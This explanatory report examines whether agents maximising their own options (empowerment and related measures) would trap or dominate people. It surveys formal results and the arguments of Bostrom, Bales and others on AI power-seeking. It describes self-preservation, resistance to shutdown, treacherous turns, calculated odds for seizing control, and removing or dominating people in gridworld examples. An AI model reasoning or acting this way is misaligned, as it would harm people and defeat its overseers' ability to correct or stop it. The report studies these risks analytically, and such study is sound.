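# Whether an agent that maximises its own freedom of action would dominate or trap the people around it

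## What does it mean for an agent to maximise its own freedom of action?

An agent that maximises its own freedom of action, or self-empowering agent, has one task, which is to maximise the range of different futures it can bring about through its own choices. Most artificial agents work differently. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a designer writes a reward, such as points in a game or dust collected by a robot vacuum cleaner, and the program learns whatever behaviour earns the most of it.

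In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire gave the idea a mathematical form. They were looking for one measure of success that would suit any animal or robot. They noted that animals strive for domination, that people and states strive for money and power, and that players of the board game Othello do well to keep many legal moves available. In each case, they argued, the aim is to be in a situation where one could do many different things if one wanted to. Rank and power are usually held over others, however, so an agent that pursues options in general might end up pursuing control over the people around it.

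We need a few terms to test that worry. An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses among actions. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. The horizon is how many steps ahead we look when counting possible futures. Much of the evidence comes from gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds of square cells where agents move one cell at a time. Researchers use them because they can list every state and make exact calculations.

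"Dominate" and "trap" need definitions that allow the same kind of counting. When a person and an agent share a gridworld, we can hold the agent's policy fixed, so that the agent becomes part of the person's surroundings, and count the states the person can reach by their own actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) treats a robot this way when calculating how much influence a person has. The agent traps the person if its policy reduces the count to one or a few states. It dominates the person if the count depends on which policy the agent picks and the person can do nothing to change that dependence. An agent can do either without the other. A guard who holds the only key but leaves the door open dominates a person without trapping them. A robot that breaks down in the only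 doorway traps a person but doesn't dominate them, because it can no longer choose what to do.

### Empowerment

The most widely used measure of freedom of action is empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is a later state of the world, as the agent's sensors register it. If an observer who sees only this output can work out which actions the agent took, those actions made a difference.

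Mutual information puts a number on this. It starts from entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three. The mutual information between actions A and a later state S is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The first term is large when many different outcomes occur. The second is large when outcomes stay unpredictable even when the action is known. A high score therefore requires both varied outcomes and control over them. Kiefer (2025) makes this point in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, while comparing several theories of this family.

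Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any mix of actions could give, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel. For an agent in state s with a horizon of n steps:

E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

Taking the maximum matters because mutual information can understate an agent's influence when the agent uses all its actions equally often. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 with the same effect and one with a different effect. If the agent uses them all equally often, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits), as though the agent had almost no influence. The maximum is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which matches the agent's two distinct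 options.

When the dynamics are deterministic, so that each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the derivation in *Empowerment*. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. Entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing evenly among those sequences. With N reachable states, empowerment is therefore log₂ N bits, and losing one bit means losing half of those states.

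Take an agent that can step north, south, east or west or stay put, and that remains where it is if it walks into a wall. Over a horizon of one step:

| Where the agent stands | Cells it could occupy next | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Locked cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment had the same range, from 1 to 2.32 bits, across a ten-by-ten maze with dead ends but no sealed cells. The measure applies to people as easily as to machines. By this measure, trapping someone means reducing their empowerment towards zero.

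### Having control and using it

Empowerment describes what an agent could do. An agent that maximises it works out the empowerment of the states it might move to and heads for the one with the highest, without necessarily using any of the options available there. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, compare this with a hiker who climbs to a summit and stays, because every trail starts from there. A hiker who walks down one of the trails is exerting control, while the hiker who stays is only able to exert it.

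Effective empowerment measures the second thing. It is the same mutual information calculated under the actions the agent really takes, with no maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines it for a person who acts beside a robot:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, aₜ is the human's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The same definition applies to an agent on its own if we leave out the robot.

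An agent on open floor that always steps north has an empowerment of 2.32 bits but an effective empowerment of zero, because an action that never varies carries no information. If it chooses at random between north and south, its effective empowerment is one bit. Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, so *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as a lower bound that a learning program can raise.

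*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the control an environment permits, the control an agent believes it has, and what the agent can actually carry out. Someone who wrongly thinks the door to their room is locked is free to leave by the first measure but confined by the second. An agent could therefore limit what people do by changing what they believe they can do, even if their surroundings stay the same.

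### Counting paths instead of outcomes

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, came to freedom of action from physics. They considered every path that a system might follow from its present state over a time τ, given random jolts from its surroundings, and took the entropy of the whole collection. They called the result causal path entropy:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

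X stands for the present state, x(t) for a path that starts there, and k_B for Boltzmann's constant, which fixes the units. The integral runs over all such paths. The quantity is large when many different paths are about equally likely and small when a few paths dominate. Wissner-Gross and Freer then defined a force that pushes the system in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest:

F = T_c ∇S_c

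T_c sets the strength of the force. In the simulations, the force drove a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it there. In a third simulation, a disk too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into the tube, which freed an object inside. The program contained no instruction to balance the pole or use the tool.

The third measure is more recent. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act so as to make their future actions and states as varied as possible, and call this the maximum occupancy principle. The value of a state s under a policy π is:

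V_π(s) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first entropy measures the variety in the agent's choices, and the second measures the variety in what happens after each choice. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a short list of conditions. The main ones are that rare paths count for more than common ones and that the occupancy of a long path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

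Empowerment and occupancy differ in how they treat the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. The mutual information formula used for empowerment subtracts this uncertainty, while the occupancy formula adds it whenever β is above zero.

Suppose a cell has a faulty floor that throws the agent at random onto one of five cells, whichever of five actions it picks. The agent's empowerment there is zero, because its choice does not affect where it lands. Its occupancy for that one step, with both weights set to 1, is 2.32 bits of action variety plus 2.32 bits of outcome variety, twice what ordinary floor offers. Causal path entropy does not distinguish paths the agent steers from paths that chance produces. It also depends on chance, because the force disappears if the system and its surroundings are both deterministic.

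### How the objectives differ in behaviour

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran empowerment and occupancy agents in the same worlds. One was a gridworld of four rooms with a little food in each, where an agent dies if its energy runs out. The empowerment agent went to the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells within five steps, and then moved back and forth between there and the food as it needed to eat. The occupancy agent stored up energy and wandered through all four rooms, though it walked straight to the food when its reserves ran low. In another world, a cart with a pole on it, the empowerment agent held the pole close to upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side across a wide range of angles.

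That comparison comes from the inventors of the occupancy principle, and their empowerment agents looked only three or five steps ahead. But the tendency to settle seems to extend beyond that set-up. Ji and colleagues prove that states of high empowerment lie at the centre of the region of futures an agent can reach, which gives a maximiser good reason to stay once it arrives. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), much the same team trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in a walled arena. The part of the program that maximised empowerment moved the ant to the middle and stopped it there. A second part, trained to exercise the options available from there, then sent it running in all directions.

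The agent's preference for randomness also has a limit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved randomly whatever it did. Raising β drew the occupancy agent into that room. Raising γ, which gives the distant future more weight, drew it back out, because an agent that can't control its movement may not reach food.

The sign of that term could matter a good deal for people nearby. Someone who moves unpredictably and disrupts the results of an agent's actions lowers the agent's empowerment, but can raise its occupancy if the agent's description of the world includes them. This happens with a pet behind a fence in one of the occupancy simulations.

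### Why self-preservation follows

An agent that maximises any of these three objectives will avoid death for the same reason that it avoids other dead ends, even though none of the objectives explicitly includes survival. A dead agent's actions make no difference, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. In the occupancy formula, death is a permanent state with one "action", staying there, and one outcome, so every later term in the sum is zero. Causal path entropy gives no weight to paths that leave the permitted region, and it pushes a system away from edges where its possible paths run out.

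The largest demonstration so far uses Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fends off monsters. Ji and colleagues gave their agent no reward from the game, but its single objective led it both to gather resources and to protect itself. It learned to collect wood and saplings, build a crafting table, make tools, and dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it walled itself in at night with plants and tables. Over a billion steps of experience, it learned to unlock seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method that also used no outside reward. When Ji and colleagues rewarded an agent only for staying alive, it learned to survive but never learned the more complex crafting.

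This tacitly assumes that death closes off options, which somebody has to build into the agent's world. When Klyubin and colleagues discuss adding a predator to their maze, they assume that once it has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect. Kiefer raises this point against the occupancy principle, arguing that its agents look purposeful only because the way the model divides the world into actions and states includes a survival constraint. The assumption is easy to grant for an agent whose model of the world includes its own destruction.

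Confinement is less clear-cut than death. A locked cell scores zero on empowerment if the agent senses only its position, but its occupancy score depends on how the modeller counts actions. In the gridworlds of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a wall removes the actions it blocks, so a walled-in agent has fewer actions and a lower score. If the modeller instead counts each useless push against a wall as an action, the agent keeps its full variety of actions and has no reason to avoid being locked in.

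### What the horizon and the sensors change

Empowerment measured over a short horizon can be the same for a confined agent as for a free one. Over one step, an agent in the middle of a sealed three-by-three room can reach 5 cells, as can an agent in an open field, so both have an empowerment of 2.32 bits. Over two steps, the confined agent can reach 9 cells and the free agent 13. Over five steps, the confined agent can still reach only 9 cells, or 3.17 bits, while the free agent can reach 61, or 5.93 bits.

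If the horizon is long enough for an agent to get from any cell of a maze to any other, every cell has the same empowerment and the measure gives the agent no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out for them. By the arithmetic of the deterministic case, a place with no way back still stands out, so a far-sighted self-empowering agent would be nearly indifferent among ordinary positions but would care about irreversible losses. In versions that discount the future, the discount factor γ does the job of the horizon.

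An agent's empowerment depends as much on what it can sense as on what it can do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, that a neurosurgeon may see you making a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, that control adds nothing to your empowerment. They also note that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a better place or by altering its own sensors and actuators so that it can do more and notice more of what it does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the designer's role explicit with a "sensor" that selects which components of the future state count.

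The choice of which variables to count can change everything the agent does. When Ji and colleagues counted all 42 variables describing the ant and a ball, the ant went to the centre of the arena. When they counted only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and kicked it about. In Crafter they counted only the agent's inventory, partly because an agent with control over its own health would value being able to lower it. Unlike POWER, which averages over many possible goals, the empowerment formula doesn't include goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that influence over things that no goal would ever involve therefore counts in full.

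In the oldest and simplest case, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in an open gridworld and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps. A box that the agent could not move got in its way, and lowered its empowerment nearby from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. A box that it could push but not sense made no difference. A box that it could both push and sense raised the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because each final position of the agent could now be combined with several positions of the box. They described this box as "an extra reservoir for empowerment". The formula does not distinguish between a box and a person, so someone the agent cannot move reduces its options, while someone it can push around and keep in view adds to them.

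## Why would such an agent be expected to take control from people?

The best-known argument that a powerful artificial agent would take control from people comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The agents in his examples pursue a goal such as making paperclips, and seek freedom of action because it helps them achieve that goal. His argument therefore needs some adjustment before it applies to an agent whose goal is freedom of action itself.

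### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything, including science and social skills. He suggests thinking of a general superintelligence as an "autonomous agent" instead of a tool, meaning that it could act on its own initiative and make its own plans. This doesn't determine its goals. He sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt or "liberate" itself. He thinks it equally possible that a superintelligence's only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

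Much of the danger described in Bostrom's 2003 paper comes from how capable the first superintelligence would be. It would plan better than people and could develop new technologies quickly, so it might have no rival. Bostrom writes that it could kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would turn the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

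In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave a more general reason to expect conflict. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means, would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

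An agent that counts grains of sand may place no value on survival itself, but it has a reason to survive because it can count more grains if it still exists tomorrow. Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less to the agent than the one before, but it would keep checking as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more.

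Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might threaten such an agent and are certainly physical resources. He concludes that an agent calculating the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. But he says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that we don't yet fully understand how uncertainty about rivals would affect their reasoning.

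*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) relies on the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that any attempt to stop the AI would fail. An AI without that lead might hide its plans until it was strong enough to carry them out, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. *Instrumental Convergence?*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quotes the book's conclusion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) breaks the book's argument into premises, including one that an early superintelligence could take control of every resource on Earth, including people. The conclusion therefore depends on claims about the AI's strength as well as its goals.

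The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot would resist being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is switched off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Omohundro called these "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that we wouldn't say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, even though most have good reasons to do so.

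### Freedom as a means and freedom as an end

Neither of Bostrom's papers discusses an agent that wants freedom for its own sake. The final goals in his examples are things like paperclips, digits of pi and service to humanity, and the 2003 paper mentions liberation only to say that a superintelligence need not want it. In his 2014 book, too, agents with very different final goals converge on similar means. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also treats options as a means, on the grounds that an AI system with more future options is better able to achieve whatever it values. But the orthogonality thesis allows almost any final goal, including freedom of action.

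An agent whose final goal is its own freedom of action benefits by definition from having more options. This removes a step from the argument, because Bostrom has to show that more options would benefit an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand.

A self-empowering agent is less alarming in one respect than an agent that wants options as a means to something else, which will eventually use them up. A paperclip maker that turns its steel into paperclips gives up everything else the steel could have become. A self-empowering agent would have no reason to do this unless the paperclips somehow gave it more options than the steel. It might want control over the Earth's resources, but it would be unlikely to convert the planet into a single product.

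An agent that maximises its empowerment would also be more cautious about taking risks. Suppose an agent can reach 1,024 states, which gives it an empowerment of 10 bits, and it judges risky actions by the empowerment it can expect afterwards. If it tries to seize control and succeeds, it can reach twice as many states and has 11 bits. If it fails, people switch it off and it has zero. The attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. An agent that valued each additional state equally, as a paperclip maker might value each paperclip, would make the attempt if the chance of success were above 50 per cent.

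This caution comes from the logarithm in the formula for empowerment, and it has limits. If there is already a 10 per cent chance that people will switch the agent off, and a successful takeover would remove that risk, the threshold falls to about 82 per cent. The caution would not stop an agent nearly certain to win from trying.

### Wissner-Gross and his critics

Alexander Wissner-Gross, the physicist who developed causal path entropy with Cameron Freer, came closer to discussing freedom as an end in itself. In a 2013 io9 interview, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggested that intelligence might emerge from the effort to take control of the world, or more precisely of "all possible futures". This reverses the familiar story about AI, in which people build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world.

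He also said that if intelligence comes from keeping futures open, AI systems "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed". His example was an early simulation in which an agent on a pogo stick could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular pattern. He compared this to an AI trying to escape from a box. The comparison is loose, because a program that finds a fault in a simulator may only be pursuing its objective in a situation that the programmer modelled badly, without representing anything outside the simulation.

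When io9 asked whether a superintelligence of this kind would be friendly, Wissner-Gross replied that there was no universal answer yet. He noted that trading algorithms compete with each other for scarce resources and seem to have become somewhat indifferent to the human economy. But he said that cooperation emerged in one of his own simulations because it gave the systems more possible futures. On his account, an agent will cooperate when that opens more futures than competing does, so people whose cooperation would offer it little can't be sure it will cooperate with them.

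Wissner-Gross said of the theory, "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence," in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013). According to the science writer Philip Ball's *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that the physics was "made up", since real particles don't look ahead and move to keep their futures open. Davis told Ball that physicists might like the theory because a single equation produces something resembling intelligence, but that psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about parsimony.

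Ball defended the paper in part, arguing that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed an invented rule, and learn something from the answer. But after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, he came to share much of the critics' scepticism. According to the video, the software could earn money by trading stocks, but Ball couldn't tell whether it had made any real money or had only performed adequately in a simple market simulation.

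*Comment* (2013) argues that the force that should produce intelligent behaviour can be zero. If a system's next state depends only on its present state, its path entropy is a sum of contributions from each moment. If the random jolts are also equally strong everywhere, these contributions are the same wherever the system starts, so no direction leads to higher path entropy. The objection applies to any version of the theory that divides time into steps. Walls may avoid the problem, because a jolt near a wall can't have the same effects as a jolt in the open. Researchers have continued to use the measure. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), for example, builds on work in which groups of simulated agents form spatial patterns by following increases in path entropy.

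These criticisms weaken the claim that seeking control produces intelligence, and therefore the claim that any intelligent system will resist confinement. They matter much less if a designer gives a capable system the objective of keeping its options open. Researchers have already built small agents with that objective, including the empowerment agent that learned to survive in Crafter. We can ask what such an agent would do to people without deciding where intelligence comes from.

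### From more options to loss of control

For a self-empowering agent, the argument for expecting a takeover has five premises and a conclusion:

1. More options are better for the agent, by the standard of its own objective.
2. People limit the agent's options, either because they use space and resources that it could use or because they can stop it. This requires scarcity or conflict.
3. The agent would have more options if people had less control, and no peaceful arrangement would give it as many. This requires a conflict that trade or cooperation can't resolve.
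4. The agent can take control from people at a risk that is worth accepting. This requires superior strength, or at least a good chance of winning.
5. Nothing in the agent's objective or design outweighs what it would gain.
6. Therefore the agent takes control, and people lose it.

The claim that more options are better is true by definition for a self-empowering agent. For agents with other goals, it is a version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which several theorems on power-seeking are meant to make precise. The last premise also holds for an agent with no other objective, unless its designers have built in a restriction.

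The remaining premises concern scarcity, conflict and strength. On scarcity, Bostrom expects mature technology to be able to turn basic matter and energy into almost anything, so an agent would always have a use for more of both. On strength, he assumes that the first superintelligence may have no serious rival. Neither claim follows from the agent's objective. An agent that maximises its own options could be weak, or could live in a world with plentiful resources, and the argument would then fail.

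### Five cells in a row

A small gridworld shows how the premise about conflict can hold or fail. Five cells, numbered 1 to 5, form a row. A person is in cell 1, and a robot is in one of the others. In one step, either can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, but they can't share a cell or pass each other. We count the states each can reach over a horizon of two steps while the other stands still, and we assume that the robot senses only its own position.

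| Robot's position | Cells the robot can reach | Robot's empowerment | Cells the person can reach | Person's empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.58 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Cell 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 bits | 1, 2 | 1 bit |
| Cell 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 bits | 1, 2, 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Cell 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.58 bits | 1, 2, 3 | 1.58 bits |

The robot does equally well in cell 3 and cell 4, so its objective gives it no reason to choose the one that leaves the person more room. The person can reach three cells if the robot stands in cell 4, but only two if it stands in cell 3. Whether the robot traps the person in two cells depends on how the programmer told it to break ties.

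The robot has a reason to stay out of cell 2, where it would pin the person in place, because it would lose 0.42 bits of its own empowerment there. But this reason disappears if the robot looks three steps ahead instead of two. It can then reach four cells from any position in the table, so it has 2 bits of empowerment in all of them and no reason to avoid trapping the person completely. The person's empowerment still ranges from zero, when the robot is in cell 2, to 2 bits, when the robot is in cell 5.

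If the person disappears, a robot in cell 3 with a horizon of two steps can reach all five cells and has 2.32 bits instead of 2, a gain of 0.32 bits. The robot can also gain without removing anyone. If it is in cell 3 and the person is in cell 2, it can reach only three cells and has 1.58 bits. If the person retreats to cell 1, the robot has 2 bits, so it gains 0.42 bits by backing the person into the end of the row.

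An agent harms someone by indifference if it could have done just as well without harming them, as when the robot chooses cell 3 over cell 4. It harms someone by incentive if sparing them would have left it worse off, as when the robot removes the person.

A designer could send the robot to cell 4 with any bonus, however small, for leaving the person more room. But to stop the robot from removing the person, the designer would need a penalty larger than 0.32 bits, and the penalty would have to grow with how much the person was blocking. In an open world where the robot could reach 1,000 cells and the person blocked only one, removal would add just 0.0014 bits. It could add far more in a corridor, where one person can block everything beyond them.

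Writers on AI risk sometimes use "indifference" in a broader sense. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the danger from superintelligence as "not malice, but indifference", meaning that an AI could be dangerous without actively wanting to hurt us. An agent can be indifferent to people in that sense and still have an incentive to harm them, as the robot does when the person blocks its way. Bostrom's remark that people might be threats describes a harm by incentive, and so does his remark that people are resources, if the agent can't get as much elsewhere.

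Wissner-Gross later offered a reason to think that such agents would avoid destroying things. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, he argues that destructive acts would be "highly unintelligent" because they tend to be hard to reverse and so reduce an agent's future freedom. The five-cell example shows that this isn't always true. Removing the person is irreversible, but it lets the robot reach one more cell. Because the robot senses only its own position, losing the person doesn't reduce the freedom it measures.

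His argument works better for a robot that also senses whether the person is there. Suppose this robot is in cell 3 and can remove the person at any time by an action that takes one step. Within two steps, it can end up in any of four cells with the person still present, or in any of three cells with the person gone, which makes seven states, or 2.81 bits. After removing the person, it can reach only the five cells, or 2.32 bits, so it does better by leaving the person alive and keeping the ability to remove them. The person survives, but the robot dominates them, because it decides whether they can go on acting and they can do nothing about it.

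These calculations assume that the other party does not act. Simulations in which both parties act are a better guide to cases where a person steps aside, fights back or offers to help.

### When an AI's power doesn't disempower people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether people would have to lose theirs. Bales first distinguishes two meanings of "power": power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over, the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise wouldn't.

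Power-to is the ability to do things, and an agent can gain it without gaining power-over, which is power over someone else. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, while the people who take the cure can do more as well. The instrumental convergence thesis and the formula for empowerment are both about power-to. It would therefore be a mistake to argue that people must lose out because AI systems will gain power and one party's power is always another's loss. Bales points out that this argument starts with power-to and then switches to power-over.

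Bales then looks for better arguments and finds two. The first is that an AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it. He notes that only systems in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability would have both the ability and the motive to do this. A weaker system couldn't control people, and a far more capable one might not bother, because it would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through this zone. But perhaps any system able to control people would already be so capable that it didn't need to.

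Even a system inside the zone would have reason to use force only if force were more effective than trade. Countries often trade for the products of each other's labour because war damages even the winner. An AI that used force would invite retaliation, and people could call on whatever other AI systems they controlled. This gives a reason to doubt the premise that no peaceful arrangement would leave the agent with as many options. A self-empowering agent with a lot to lose would have a further reason to prefer trade, because its logarithmic objective makes it cautious. That reason weakens as the agent gets stronger and becomes less likely to lose a fight.

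Bales's other argument, which doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, is that an AI gaining power-to may take land, energy or materials that people need, even if those people pose no threat and have nothing to offer it. He argues that for this to cause serious harm, the AI would probably need a large-scale, long-term goal that more resources would always help it achieve. Systems with modest goals would need few resources each, although a great many of them together might still exhaust the world's supply.

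How far this applies to a self-empowering agent depends largely on how far ahead it looks and what its sensors detect. A robot that looks two steps ahead and senses only its own position has no use for a distant power station. If it looked decades ahead and sensed everything it could build or move, almost any resource would let it reach more states. Its objective would then be about as open-ended as the goals Bostrom worries about, though each additional state would be worth less than the last because the objective uses the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

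Bales also distinguishes several ways people could lose power. He uses "domination" more narrowly than this report has, to mean illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them in this sense. He calls it "incapacitation" when people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, and "disenfranchisement" when humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

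People could suffer one of these losses without the other. Bales imagines AI systems that leave most of the Earth's resources to people and take the rest of the galaxy. People could still live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened. He suggests that even purely self-interested systems might settle for this if people had weapons destructive enough to make seizing the Earth too risky. In that case, the premise about superior strength would be false on Earth, though still true everywhere else.

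Bales concludes that the case for radical human disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have goals of very broad scope and pursue power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. A self-empowering agent meets some of his conditions because it has a goal that rewards power-to. Its designers decide how far ahead it looks and what it counts. The world they put it in determines whether it could overpower people and whether it would gain more by force than by trade.

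## What do the mathematical results on power-seeking prove?

Bostrom defended the instrumental convergence thesis informally, and other researchers have since tried to prove parts of it. Their theorems show that a wide range of goals favour taking resources and keeping options open. They show much less about what happens to people, mainly because they describe a world with a single agent.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

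Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into separate regions. At each step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores:

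U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever strategy gives the highest total score, so it is indifferent to what happens in a region if nothing that happens there changes the region's score. We want to know whether the agent will leave such a region alone if people live there.

Whether the agent takes resources from the region depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", meaning a plan that returns every resource it uses and yields something extra, much as solar panels can generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent could carry out such a plan with resources it would otherwise leave idle, at least one of its optimal strategies takes resources from the region. Another optimal strategy may leave the region alone, so any harm to the people there is harm by indifference. But if the extra resources would let the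 agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes something from the region, and the harm is harm by incentive.

They illustrate this with a toy world made of bits, and a very small version shows the effect. Region A holds the bits 0 0 0, and region H, where the people live, holds 1 0 1. The agent can permanently destroy any bit by burning it, which yields a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It scores one point for each 1 in A and nothing for H. If it leaves H alone, it can score at most one point, by burning one bit of A and flipping another. If it burns all three bits of H, it can flip all three bits of A and score three.

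Caring about H a little would not protect the people. Another theorem shows that every optimal strategy still takes something from H unless the agent values the best state of H at least two points more than the worst, which is the amount it gains in A. An agent that cares a lot about H and wants 1s there sets nearly every bit to 1 or burns it, regardless of the arrangement the people preferred.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent able to take energy from both the Earth and space will do so, unless stripping the Earth uses up more than it yields. They are replying to some writers who expect a powerful AI to leave people alone because space holds far more energy than the Earth. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds around a hundred million more in living matter. Their agent will trade with people only while trade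 brings in more than seizure would.

The theorems don't establish that seizure would bring in more resources. The model represents people only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions, and the agent knows every response in advance. If the inhabitants could make the agent use up more resources in seizing the region than it gained, the agent would have no reason under the theorems to attack. The model therefore assumes that the agent is stronger than the inhabitants and works out what follows.

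### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study how many goals make it worthwhile for an agent to keep its options open. The agent's world has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent follows a policy that is optimal for that function.

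They measure how well placed the agent is by its POWER, which is the average value an optimal agent could obtain from a state, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

R is one possible reward function, and V* is the maximum total discounted reward an agent could collect under R from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

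Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the agent can move in one step to any of n states, including its current one, and stay there, its POWER is the expected value of the highest of those n rewards, which is n/(n + 1).

| States the agent can choose among | POWER | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
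| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

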